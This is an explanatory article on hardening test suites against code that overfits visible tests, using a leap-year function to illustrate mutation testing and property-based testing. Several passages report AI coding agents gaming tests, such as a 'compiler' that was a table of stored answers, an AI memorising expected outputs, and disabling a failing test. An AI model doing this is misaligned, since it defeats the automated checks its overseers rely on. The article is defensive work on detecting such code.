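# Adversarial Test Generation for Hardening Specifications Against Code That Overfits Known Examples

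## How can code pass every test and still be wrong?

In adversarial test generation, one person, program or AI model writes code, and another writes tests intended to break it. The aim is to catch code that works on the examples its author knew about but fails on others. Most of the ideas come from ordinary software testing and are decades old, but AI has made it more important to know what passing a test proves. As Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench*, coding agents (AI systems that write and revise whole programs) now produce more code than any developer can review, so oversight depends on automated tests.

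### What a test consists of

A test runs a program on some input and checks the output. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into four parts: the input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is right. The oracle may be just an expected answer written down beforehand. A test suite is a collection of tests. Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2018), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, give the usual convention that a suite accepts a program if every test passes and rejects it if any test fails.

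The oracle is based on the specification, which states, in prose, examples, tests or formulas, what the program must do. Mughal and Bilal illustrate theirs with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400.

Suppose the function must handle the years 1 to 10,000, and the programmer has four known cases: 2000 is true, 1900 is false, 2023 is false, and 2024 is true. These are visible tests, which the programmer, human or AI, can read or run while writing the code. Held-out tests check the same specification, but the programmer never sees them, and they are used only to judge the result. The four visible tests also act as a very partial specification, since they leave the other 9,996 years open.

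### Two wrong programs with perfect scores

Here are two programs that pass all four tests.

```python
def lookup_table(year):
    answers = {2000: True, 1900: False, 2023: False, 2024: True}
    return answers.get(year, False)

def near_miss(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900
```

The lookup table stores the four known answers and returns false for any other year. It is right about only two of the 2,425 leap years in the range, so it is wrong for 2,423 years. The near miss returns true for every year divisible by 4 except 1900. It is wrong for only 74 years, which are the other century years not divisible by 400.

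Both programs show test overfitting, meaning that they pass the visible tests but fail other cases that the specification covers. They differ greatly in generality, which is how far a program behaves correctly on inputs that the specification covers but the visible tests do not. The near miss is right for 99.3% of the 9,996 untested years, and the table for 75.8%. The table's score overstates its generality, because most years are not leap years and a program that always returned false would do about as well.

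Two further tests separate the programs.

| Year | Correct answer | Lookup table | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | false | false | true (wrong) |
| 2028 | true | false (wrong) | true |

The near miss fails the test "2100 is false", but the table passes it because it returns false for almost everything. The table fails the test "2028 is true", which the near miss passes. Neither test is better in general, because each catches a different mistake.

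Mistakes of this kind get past test suites that people rely on. *Who Judges the Judge* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023) examined 939 problems from online judges, which mark programming exercises automatically, and 541,552 solutions that the platforms' own tests had accepted. For 43.4% of the problems, at least one accepted solution was wrong. The tests ran every line of 88.2% of the wrong solutions, so skipped lines don't explain most of these mistakes. The near miss shows how this can happen, because the first test runs its only line of logic.

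### Hardening, defined

Let S be the set of correct programs, meaning those that do what the specification requires on every input it covers. Let A(T) be the set of programs that pass every test in suite T. A false acceptance is a wrong program that passes every test, so it is in A(T) but not in S. A false rejection is a correct program that fails at least one test, so it is in S but not in A(T).

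Hardening means adding or correcting tests so that the suite accepts fewer wrong programs and still accepts the correct ones. In the simplest case the suite begins with no false rejections, and hardening shrinks A(T) while keeping all of S inside it. Adding a test t does the shrinking automatically, because

A(T ∪ {t}) = A(T) ∩ A({t}).

After a test is added, every program that failed before still fails, and some that passed may now fail. The equation doesn't guarantee that the newly rejected programs are wrong. That guarantee requires every program in S to pass the new test. Correcting a faulty test, by contrast, can let correct programs back in.

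A test suite can err by rejecting correct programs or by accepting wrong ones, and both errors have to count because either is trivial to avoid alone. Brown University's course page *(Early) Testing for Programming* gives the example of an empty suite, which never rejects a correct program but is useless. A suite containing a test that nothing can pass accepts no wrong programs, but it also rejects every correct one. The ideal is A(T) = S, meaning that the suite accepts exactly the correct programs. Tretmans, in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence*, calls such a suite sound, because no correct program fails it, and exhaustive, because no wrong program passes it.

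False rejections happen in practice. Wrenn and colleagues marked student programs with other students' test suites as well as the instructor's, keeping only the suites that the instructor's own program passed. On one assignment, the share of programs marked faulty rose from 28% to 89% because some tests required more than the assignment did. For example, if an exercise asks for numbers arranged in a search tree but does not say which branch duplicates belong in, a test that requires the left branch will reject valid programs that use the right. For the leap-year function, an equivalent test would require an error message for year 0, which is outside the specified range.

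AI systems make the same mistake. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to write checks for 291 requirements taken from real software projects. They ran each set of checks against one program that violated the requirement and at least two that satisfied it. No agent got all the verdicts right on more than 63% of the tasks. Each agent detected the violation in a larger share of tasks, by 11 to 22 percentage points, but in some of those its checks also raised false alarms by rejecting programs that satisfied the requirement. The true error rates may be higher, because an experiment can only try samples of the programs inside and outside S.

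S is also an idealisation because engineers and users can disagree about what a system should do. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, reject the assumption that a system has a single true oracle for this reason. The calendar rules define S for leap years, but S may be unclear in some cases for a half-written feature request, which would make any count of false acceptances imprecise.

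Harman and colleagues also use the term "hardening test" in a different sense, for a test that passes on the current version of a program and would fail on some faulty later version. Such a test can pass on code that is already wrong. In their example, a new product record should start with an empty list of suppliers, but a carelessly written test also passes when there is no list at all. The test guards against some future faults but misses this one in the current code. Hardening against the specification would mean tightening the test so that it passes only when the list exists and is empty.

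### Why more tests cannot settle it

For any finite visible suite that a correct program can pass, some lookup table passes it as well. The proof takes two lines:

1. For each input xᵢ in the suite, let yᵢ be the output of a correct program, and write "if the input is xᵢ, return yᵢ; otherwise return d".
2. That program passes every test, and if the specification rules out even one output on an input outside the suite, choosing that output as d makes the program wrong.

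*Automatic Programming* (2024) illustrates the problem with a single example, "input 2, output 4". A program could match it by adding the input to itself, multiplying it by itself, or checking whether the input is 2 and returning 4, so the example is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

A function that returns true or false for each of 10,000 years can behave in 2^10,000 ways, and only one of them is correct. Each year tested halves the number of behaviours that pass, so four tests leave 2^9,996 and 100 tests still leave 2^9,900. Only a suite that tests every year narrows them to one.

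Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) contains the classic statement of the limits of testing: it can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

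Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The undated post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them. A computer could test the leap-year function on all 10,000 years in well under a second, provided somebody supplied 10,000 trustworthy answers. Most useful programs, like the multiplier, have too many possible inputs to test this way.

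*Software Engineering Techniques* (edited by Buxton and Randell, 1970), the report of a NATO conference held in Rome in October 1969, records a disagreement about testing. Alan Perlis held that a number of well-studied test cases would be enough, and that the real problem was to isolate the right ones. Dijkstra disagreed, and in the lecture *On the reliability of programs* he also doubted that automatic generators of test cases would help. He proposed looking inside the program and reasoning about its structure instead. That would certainly expose the four-row table, because its flaw is obvious to anyone who reads it.

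Adversarial test generation is closer to Perlis's position. The lookup-table argument still applies to it, so the defence must depend on how tests are chosen and who sees them, as well as how many there are. Most of the 2^9,996 surviving behaviours are gibberish that no programmer would produce. Wrenn and colleagues therefore require a suite to be thorough only against the bugs that programmers are likely to make, which are a far smaller set.

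Hiding tests and choosing them carefully help against different mistakes. If the tests stay hidden, the table cannot contain their answers, and eleven years picked at random have a 95% chance of breaking it. Fewer than one year in a hundred exposes the near miss, so the same 95% chance takes about 400 random years. A tester who thought about century years would need only one test. But once the programmer can see "2100 is false", they can pass that test by adding a second exception, and the code still misclassifies 73 years.

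### Memorising and honest failure

A programmer can overfit code to its tests on purpose or by accident. Zhao and colleagues found a C "compiler" that was really a table of stored answers, but they report that such deliberate exploits are rare. More often, the agents wrote parts that each passed their own tests but failed when a task needed several parts together.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that does not involve cheating. According to a bug report, Django, a framework for building websites, displayed certain stored values in Python's notation instead of JSON, a common data format. The visible test contained only one ordinary value. An AI model revised its code until that value displayed correctly, but the revised code showed a blank placeholder for values that JSON cannot represent, and the held-out test required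 those values to appear as plain text.

Ahmed and colleagues also measured how often bug fixes by two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, pass one test but fail others. Among fixes that passed a test generated from the bug report, 21.8% of Claude's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the held-out tests. In this part of the experiment, a separate system had written the generated tests and the fixes had not yet been revised to pass them, so memorising those tests cannot explain the failures. Some of the failures may be due to weak tests rather than weak code, because the experiment did not separate the two.

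The suite records only passes and failures, so its results don't show whether the near miss came from a programmer who misremembered the calendar or from one who knew the rule, saw a failing test for 1900 and patched around it. Tampering with the test machinery, such as by disabling a failing test, is a different problem that better tests do not solve.

### Two questions for the evidence

To test whether hardened suites detect more wrong code, researchers can run the old and new suites on the same collection of programs and count how many wrong programs each suite accepts and how many correct ones it rejects. The programs do not change in response to the tests.

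The other claim is that using hardened suites produces better code. In this case the programs change, because a person or an AI model uses the test results to write, revise or select code, or to train a model. Testing this claim means comparing code produced with the ordinary suite to code produced with the hardened one, on held-out tests that were not used to produce either. The held-out tests are also finite, so a good score on them is evidence, but not proof, that the code works in general.

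A test suite that detects wrong programs does not necessarily lead to correct ones. Adding "2100 is false" and "2028 is true" to the four leap-year tests makes the suite reject both wrong programs. But if whoever wrote the lookup table sees the same six tests, the result may be a six-row table that passes them all.

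## How does mutation testing show what a test suite misses?

The tests "2100 is false" and "2028 is true" were easy to find because both wrong programs were already known. Someone hardening a real suite rarely has wrong programs to work from. Mutation testing creates them by breaking copies of a working program in small ways. If a broken copy still passes the suite, the suite has a gap, and the change in that copy shows where it is.

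### The procedure

1. Start from a program that passes the suite. For hardening, this is usually a reference solution, a program that testers treat as correct and can use to compute expected answers.
2. Make many copies and change one small thing in each. Testers call the copies mutants, and they call the rules for changing them, such as "replace < with <=" or "delete a statement", mutation operators.
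3. Run the suite on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if the mutant fails that test. A mutant that passes every test survives.
4. Read each survivor and look for an input on which it and the original program give different outputs.
5. Add a test for that input, with the answer that the specification requires, and run the suite again.

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) calls a surviving mutant "a specific, named gap" and passes the survivors to a second AI model that writes tests to kill them.

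For some survivors, step 4 has no answer, because the change makes no difference to what the program does. These are equivalent mutants. No test can kill them without also failing the original program, so the mutation score leaves them out:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Testers should also remove mutants that don't compile and mutants that duplicate each other or the original, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*. These are easy to spot, but equivalent mutants are harder to identify, so testers often leave them in and accept a score that is slightly too low.

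No tool can automatically remove every equivalent mutant, meaning one that always behaves like the original program. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues prove this in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980). Suppose a method could always generate tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant. One could then tell whether a mutant is equivalent by running it and the original on those tests and comparing the results. But deciding whether two programs always behave alike is impossible in general, so no such test-generation method can exist.

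### Seven mutants of the leap-year function

The reference solution for the leap-year function is one line:

```python
def reference(year):
    return (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0) or year % 400 == 0
```

The table shows seven mutants of it, the known cases that kill each one, and a new test for each gap.

| Change to the reference | Killed by known cases | New test that kills it |
|---|---|---|
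| Last test negated: `year % 400 != 0` | 2000, 1900, 2023 | not needed |
| `or` becomes `and` | 2000, 2024 | not needed |
| `% 100` becomes `% 200` | 1900 | not needed |
| `% 400` becomes `% 200` | none | 2200 is false |
| `% 400` becomes `% 1000` | none | 2400 is true |
| `% 4` becomes `% 8` | none | 2028 is true |
| `year % 4 == 0` becomes `year % 4 <= 0` | none | none exists |

The last mutant is equivalent, because the remainder after dividing a year by 4 is never below zero. The known cases kill three of the other six, so the score is 3/6. Someone who missed the equivalence would report 3/7 and try to write a test for the last mutant, which no test can kill.

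Each of the other surviving mutants leads to a test. The mutant that replaces 400 with 200 is wrong only on years divisible by 200 but not by 400, and none of the known cases is such a year. Only 25 years between 1 and 10,000 fit that description, so a tester picking years at random from that range would need about 1,200 picks to have a 95% chance of hitting one. Comparing the mutant with the reference finds one, 2200, almost at once.

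Adding tests for 2200, 2400 and 2028 brings the score to 6/6. Both wrong programs from the previous section also fail the new tests, even though neither is among the mutants. The near miss returns true for 2200, and the lookup table returns false for 2400 and 2028.

Even a full score shows only that the tests catch the mutants that were used. A program could follow the correct rule up to the year 3000 and after that check only whether the year is divisible by 4. It would pass all seven tests but be wrong about 52 years. A tester who had thought of that mutant would have added a test for a later century year.

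### Why coverage is a weaker guide

Programmers more often judge a suite by its coverage, the share of the code that its tests run. A single test gives the one-line leap-year function 100% line coverage. Stricter kinds of coverage don't help here either. A year can take four paths through the function's conditions: not divisible by 4, divisible by 4 but not by 100, divisible by 100 but not by 400, or divisible by 400. The known cases 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 cover all four paths but still miss half of the mutants.

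Wang and colleagues sort surviving mutants by why the tests miss them. Some survive because no test runs the changed code. Others survive because the tests run it only on inputs for which the change has no effect, as when the mutant that divides by 8 is tested on 2024. The rest produce a wrong value somewhere, but no test checks that value. Coverage can reveal only the code that no test runs. A suite that called the function on all 10,000 years without checking the results would have perfect coverage but kill only mutants that crash.

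### Two assumptions

Real programmers rarely make mistakes as simple as writing `and` for `or`, or at least their tests catch the ones they make. Mutation testing relies on two assumptions from the 1970s to justify expecting that tests which catch such simple mistakes will also catch others.

One is the coupling effect. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that in many cases tests that uncover simple errors "are also effective in uncovering much more complex errors". The leap-year tests are a small example. Each targets a single wrong number, and together they expose a program that has no calendar rule at all.

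The other is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a programmer who understands the task writes a program that is correct or close to correct. Budd and colleagues turn this into an argument. Let P be the program under test, and let Φ be the set of programs close to P.

1. By the hypothesis, P is correct or some program in Φ is.
2. Suppose P passes every test, and every program in Φ that behaves differently from P fails at least one.
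3. Then no program that behaves differently from P can be the correct one, so P itself must be correct.

The set Φ is far too large to run in full, so testers run only the mutants that differ from P by a single change and rely on the coupling effect to cover the rest.

Budd and colleagues proved that this works for decision tables, a very simple kind of program. Each rule in a decision table gives the actions to take for some combination of yes, no and "don't care" answers to a fixed set of conditions. Each mutant changes one "don't care" to a yes or a no. A table with n conditions may have 2^n different inputs, but it has at most two mutants per entry, so a fairly small suite can kill them all. If that suite also exercises every rule, and each rule has a distinct set of actions, it rules out every other table that has the same conditions and actions but behaves differently. The result fails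 without distinct actions. The paper gives two tables that agree on eight tests but differ on another input, even though those eight tests kill every mutant of one of the tables.

So the coupling effect is not a law. For ordinary programs, how often it holds has to be measured.

### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) gives the best-known measurement of whether mutants resemble real faults. The team collected 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs, and made 230,000 mutants of the fixed versions. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that differed by one test. The weaker suite missed the bug, and the stronger one contained the new or improved test that exposed it. If mutants resemble real faults, the stronger suite should also kill more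 mutants.

The mutation score rose in 362 of 480 pairs, or 75%. Statement coverage, the share of statements that the tests run, rose in only 46%. The 258 pairs in which coverage did not change are the most useful comparison for hardening, because a developer watching coverage would have seen no improvement. The mutation score still rose in 59% of them.

For 95 of the 357 bugs, however, the test that exposed the bug killed no additional mutants. Better operators could have helped with 32 of these, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type. No obvious operator matched the other 63, about one in six of all the bugs. In 37 of them, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and the fix was to rewrite or substantially change it. Another bug came from multiplying two numbers to test whether either was zero, which can go wrong when the product is too large for the computer to store.

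In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) raised a different objection. A larger test suite kills more mutants and finds more bugs, so mutation score and bug detection could rise together even if mutants were useless. To separate out the effect of suite size, they pooled developer-written and automatically generated tests, and drew 10,000 suites of each size for 68 bugs in C programs and 231 in Java programs. When suite sizes varied freely, most correlations between mutation score and bug detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

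This objection weakens the correlation that Just and colleagues reported across 35,141 automatically generated suites, because they did not control for size. It matters less for their paired suites. The suites in each pair differ by a single test, so size can hardly explain why the score rose.

The two papers also give the same reason why the score is a crude measure. In the earlier study, a bug-exposing test that left coverage unchanged killed only two extra mutants on average, out of roughly 640 per bug. Papadakis and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved much like the real bug. The score therefore depends far more on irrelevant mutants than on the few that resemble a real bug.

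Even so, they found that aiming for a high score helps. The 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores were better at finding bugs than random suites of the same size, by an average of 11% for the Java programs and 46% for the C programs. Those averages leave out the bugs for which the improvement wasn't statistically significant, which were 40% of the Java bugs and 13% of the C bugs. A small difference in mutation score is therefore poor evidence that one suite is better than another, but working through the surviving mutants is a reasonable way to improve a suite.

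### Where a lookup table fits

All of this evidence concerns mistakes by people who were trying to write working software. A lookup table violates the competent programmer hypothesis because it is nowhere near a correct program. No single change to the leap-year reference turns it into a list of four stored answers. Budd and colleagues allowed for such cases. They conclude from a passed mutation test that the program is either correct or "pathological", meaning it was not written by a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task. An AI system that stores the expected answers may be competent, but it is working on the different task of passing the tests.

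The three new leap-year tests caught the four-row table anyway, but almost any test of another leap year would have done the same. A longer table that included the new answers would pass again, and the suite's mutation score would still be 6/6, because the score depends only on the suite and the mutants.

Seven of the real bugs that Just and colleagues could not match to any mutant came from extra code that the fix had to delete, including code for special cases. The clause `year != 1900` in the near miss is the same sort of mistake. Standard mutation operators alter or remove existing code, but they do not add a new exception for one input.

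Testers can also mutate the suspicious program instead of a reference. Changing the table's default answer from false to true produces a mutant that passes all four known tests, because none of them covers a year outside the table. The surviving mutant reveals this gap, but a test that kills it may not catch the original table. For example, the original table also passes the test "2025 is false", which kills the mutant. A tester could catch the table with "2028 is true", which it fails because it returns false for every year it doesn't list.

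### Mutants written by language models

A language model might produce useful mutants that rule-based operators cannot. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 851 real Java bugs. For each bug, they gave the corrected code to a mutation tool and counted the bug as detected if at least one of the tool's mutants failed the same tests that expose the bug. The model-based methods detected 76.47% of the bugs on average, and the rule-based tools detected 41.64%.

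The gap between the averages exaggerates the difference between rule-based and model-based methods. The averages are weighted, and one tool, PIT, made about 94% of the rule-based mutants but detected only 40.1% of the bugs. Major, the other rule-based tool, detected 66.9%, more than BugFarm, one of the three model-based methods. The best method was the researchers' own prompt, which included six examples of real bugs and detected 91.1% when used with DeepSeek-V3.

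Many of the Java bugs had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. As a check, the researchers included 246 bugs from programming contests held in the spring of 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. With their prompt, GPT-4o detected 208 of these and Major detected 138, so GPT-4o's advantage does not come from remembering old bugs.

Variety may be part of the explanation. About 69% of Major's mutants differed from the original by the smallest possible edit, compared to 46% for the best model-based method. However, more than a fifth of the model-based method's mutants did not compile, and 7.5% were duplicates. Existing tests also killed about 75% of its mutants, compared to 52% of Major's. A mutant that the suite already kills does not reveal a gap, so the method's mutants are less useful for hardening than the detection figures alone would indicate.

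### Mutants that pass the known tests

One remedy is to show the model the tests and ask for a mutant that passes them. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, using EvalPlus, a collection of short Python exercises from the older benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise has a few original tests (on average, about eight for HumanEval and three for MBPP) and a much larger extended suite.

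Each model received the exercise and a correct solution. In the "test-aware" condition, it also received the original tests, with instructions to find a blind spot in them, plan a minimal change to the solution, and trace the resulting mutant through every test before answering. In the "test-blind" condition, it did not receive the tests. The model had one attempt per exercise and could not run any code. An attempt succeeded if the mutant overfit the original tests, meaning that it passed all of them but failed at least one test in the extended suite.

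These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the five models on this task, beside those for mutmut, a rule-based tool.

| Benchmark | Test-aware | Test-blind | mutmut |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 87.8% (144 of 164) | 12.2% (20 of 164) | 4.4% (126 of 2,841) |
| MBPP | 79.1% (299 of 378) | 23.0% (87 of 378) | 5.7% (195 of 3,427) |

Seeing the tests helped all five models. Even GPT 4.1 Mini, the weakest, went from 5.5% to 31.7% on HumanEval. When the models couldn't see the tests, most of their mutants ran but failed one of the original tests, so they were real bugs that the suite already caught.

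The percentages for mutmut make it look worse than it was, because it generated about 17 mutants per HumanEval exercise while the model wrote one. It produced 126 successful mutants for HumanEval, not far behind the model's 144. The two differ more in how many mutants a person would have to read. Outside an experiment, a tester has no extended suite to sort the survivors and sees only which mutants passed the existing tests. On HumanEval, 305 of mutmut's mutants passed those tests, and the extended suite confirmed 41% of them as faulty. The test-aware model had 153 survivors, of which 94% were confirmed as faulty. Reading mutants takes up developers' time. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2018), in *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing*, measured the burden of unproductive mutants and concluded that killing every mutant is "neither practical nor desirable".

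How the model receives the tests seems to matter. According to Kiele and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Wang's group got slightly worse results with a version of its prompt that included the tests. They suspect that this prompt gave the tests only as background, whereas their own told the model to get past them. Feedback can also take the place of seeing the tests in advance. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could make up to three attempts and was told how each one failed, its test-blind success rate on HumanEval rose from 12.2% to 83.5%, and its test-aware rate rose to 98.2%. The feedback named an input that had caught the mutant, so later test-blind attempts did have some information about the tests.

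There were more test-aware mutants, but they were not clearly harder to catch. In a typical configuration, the median successful test-aware mutant failed between 10% and 30% of the extended tests, much like the mutants from the other two methods. By comparison, the leap-year mutant with 200 in place of 400 fails on one year in 400.

Some of the mutants passed the extended suites too. One of the researchers read all 65 of these that Gemini 3.1 Pro had produced in the test-aware condition and judged 49 to be real faults that EvalPlus had missed. Nine were equivalent to the correct solution. The other seven depended on something the exercise left open, such as which value to keep when merging dictionaries that share a key. One of the 49 concerned how often an empty string occurs inside another string, and programmers might reasonably disagree about whether the exercise covers that. Only one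 person labelled the mutants, so the figure of 49 is best read as an estimate.

The mutants in this study are similar to the near miss because the prompts asked for one subtle bug, and the main prompt also told the model not to rewrite the function or introduce arbitrary "magic numbers". Those rules keep the mutants realistic as human mistakes, but they also exclude a table of stored answers and arguably the special case for 1900, which a programmer might write after seeing one test fail.

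## How does property-based testing defeat memorised answers?

A programmer can pass any fixed list of tests by memorising the answers. Property-based testing draws new inputs on each run, so the programmer can't know in advance which answers to store. Nobody has written down the right answers for those inputs, so the tester instead checks a property, a statement that must hold for every valid input. For example, sorting a list must not add or lose any items.

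### A developer who does the minimum

In *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (F# for Fun and Profit, 2014), the programmer Scott Wlaschin imagines a lazy and malicious developer who writes the least code that passes each test. The task is to add two numbers. When the tester checks that 1 + 2 is 3, the developer writes a function that returns 3 for those two numbers and 0 for any others. When the tester adds 2 + 2, the developer adds a second special case. When the tester checks a list of four sums, the developer writes a table of those four sums.

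The tester then draws 100 random pairs of numbers. The developer cannot store answers for pairs that nobody has picked yet, but now the tester needs the correct sum for each pair. Computing it with `+` would mean writing the function twice. So the tester looks for properties of addition that a test can check without knowing any sums. The developer gets past the first three:

- **The order of the numbers doesn't matter.** Multiplication passes.
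- **Adding 1 twice is the same as adding 2.** Multiplication fails, but a function that always returns 0 passes both tests.
- **Adding 0 changes nothing.** Returning 0 now fails. The developer switches to a function that adds correctly if either number is below 10 and multiplies otherwise. It passes all three tests, because the last two only ever add 0, 1 or 2.

A fourth property, that (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z), exposes this function.

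Even these four properties can miss a wrong program if the inputs are badly chosen. For example, a function that returns the larger of its two inputs satisfies three of the properties for all non-negative numbers, and breaks the rule about adding 1 twice only when the starting number is 0 or 1. The tester's first random generator picked from about two billion non-negative numbers, so it would almost never pick either. A generator that included negative numbers would catch the function quickly, because "adding" 0 to −5 would give 0 instead of −5.

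### Generators, properties and shrinking

QuickCheck (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) automates this kind of testing for Haskell programs. The programmer writes each property as an ordinary function, and the tool tries it on random inputs. Hypothesis (MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds, 2019) does the same for Python.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give a general form for what such a test checks about a program f:

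for every input x, if pre(x) then P(x, f(x))

Here pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property. A generator draws a sample of valid inputs, and an oracle checks P on each. This Hypothesis test checks the leap-year function on century years:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

century_years = st.integers(1, 100).map(lambda c: 100 * c)

@given(century_years)
def test_is_leap(year):
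    assert is_leap(year) == reference(year)
```

The generator picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and multiplies it by 100. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If one fails, Hypothesis shrinks it, which means searching for a simpler input that also fails. The near miss might first fail on the year 7300, which shrinking would then reduce to the year 100.

A shrinker that changed 7300 directly might try 7299, which isn't a century year. Hypothesis avoids this by changing the random choices that produced the input, as *Test-case reduction via test-case generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains. The year 7300 came from the choice 73. Hypothesis replaces 73 with smaller numbers and reruns the generator, so every year it tries is still a multiple of 100.

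A developer who patched the code only for the year 100 would gain little, because the next run would almost certainly find another century year that the function gets wrong.

### Four common kinds of property

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Invariant: a condition that each output must meet | `assert year % 4 == 0 or not is_leap(year)` |
| Round trip: undoing an operation restores the original | `assert date.fromisoformat(day.isoformat()) == day` |
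| Metamorphic relation: outputs for related inputs must be related | `assert is_leap(year) == is_leap(year + 400)` |
| Agreement with a slow but simple program | `assert fast_sort(items) == slow_sort(items)` |

The first three work without a reference solution. The fourth needs a second program, which can be far too slow for everyday use as long as it is easy to get right.

Naziri and colleagues had an AI agent write property tests for ten large programs, including databases and compilers. In a weighted sample of 500 of its tests, 47.5% mainly checked an invariant, 21.3% a metamorphic relation, 19.3% agreement with another implementation, and 3.5% a round trip.

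In one test, a simple model exposed a bug in cronie, an established program that runs jobs on a schedule. The agent wrote the model from cronie's manual in 92 lines of Python and compared it with cronie on random schedules. A job set for every second day of the week, counting from Sunday, should not run on a Monday, but cronie's own listing tool included a run at midnight on Monday.

### How many draws are enough?

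Suppose a program is wrong on a share p of the inputs that a generator can draw, each with equal probability. A single draw misses the error with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one draw exposes the program is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Across the years 1 to 10,000, the four-row lookup table is wrong on 2,423 and the near miss is wrong on 74. The figures below hold if an oracle, such as the reference solution, gives the right answer for each year drawn.

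| Program | Years drawn from | Wrong per draw | Exposed in 10 draws | Exposed in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | all years | 24.23% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Near miss | all years | 0.74% | 7% | 52% |
| Lookup table | multiples of 100 | 24% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Near miss | multiples of 100 | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A longer table doesn't help the developer much. If it stored the right answers for 1,000 random years and returned false for the rest, it would still be wrong for about 2,180 years. A test of ten years drawn at random from the full range would expose it about 91% of the time.

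For the near miss, the choice of generator matters much more than the number of draws. A single draw from the century years is more likely to expose it than 100 draws from all years. It would take about 181 draws from all years to have the same chance.

A generator that drew only century years would miss errors in other years. The rule `year % 400 == 0 or year == 2024` passes all four known cases and gives the right answer for every century year, but the wrong answer for 2,399 other years. A safer generator would draw half its years from the full range and half from the century years. Ten draws from this mixture would expose the near miss 99% of the time and the original lookup table 94%.

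A tester can also check what a generator produces. QuickCheck, created by Claessen and Hughes, can report the distribution of its test data. For the leap-year function, this report would show that only about one year in 100 was a century year.

AI agents often get the generator wrong. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing ones that generic random inputs would almost never trigger. Agents had to find them by writing tests based on the documentation. When told to write property tests, they found an average of 42.1% to 83.4% of the bugs per problem, depending on which of nine models they ran on.

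In a sample of bugs that the tests missed, 62% were missed because of a poor search for inputs. Half of these tests filtered out the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and the other half drew from a range that didn't include them. A leap-year test, for example, could filter out the inputs it needs by discarding century years as special cases.

Jing and colleagues also gave the agents a more open request to write a failing test, without mentioning properties. The agents wrote only tests with particular examples. Claude Opus 4.8 found 39.3% of the bugs this way, compared with 81.2% with the property-testing prompt. This difference does not isolate the value of properties, because Opus usually stopped after finding one bug with the open request, while the property-testing prompt included an instruction to test everything in the documentation. One weaker model, Grok 4.1 Fast, did better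 with the open request, finding 50.1% of the bugs compared with 42.1%. The benchmark's designers chose bugs that suit property tests, so the results do not show how often such bugs occur in ordinary software.

### A property can be true but weak

The leap-year rule repeats every 400 years, so a correct function must give the same answer for y and y + 400. Both years are in range for 9,600 values of y. The near miss breaks the property for only two of them, 1500 (compared with 1900) and 1900 (compared with 2300), so a hundred random draws have about a 2% chance of including either. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 never breaks the property, because adding 400 doesn't change the remainder.

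A different property catches both programs immediately. Any 400 consecutive years contain 100 multiples of 4. Four of these are multiples of 100, and one of those four is also a multiple of 400, so there are 100 − 4 + 1 = 97 leap years:

```python
assert sum(is_leap(y) for y in range(start, start + 400)) == 97
```

The divisible-by-4 program counts 100 leap years, the near miss counts 99 or 100, and the lookup table counts at most two. All three fail for every starting year, so one randomly drawn starting year is enough to reject them. The test also doesn't need an oracle for individual years.

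Requiring 97 leap years in every 400 consecutive years is strictly stronger than requiring the leap-year pattern to repeat every 400 years. The 400 years beginning at y and the 400 years beginning at y + 1 have 399 years in common. If both spans contain 97 leap years, the two years they don't share, y and y + 400, must have the same answer.

Mutation score is a better measure of a property's strength than the number of behaviours the property rules out, because it counts the mistakes caught. Checking for every possible starting year that the leap-year pattern repeats after 400 years would leave only 2^400 of the 2^10,000 possible behaviours. Checking that every 400-year span contains 97 leap years would leave about 2^315. Both rule out far more than 100 ordinary tests, which leave 2^9,900, but "divisible by 4", one of the most likely mistakes, still passes the repeat check.

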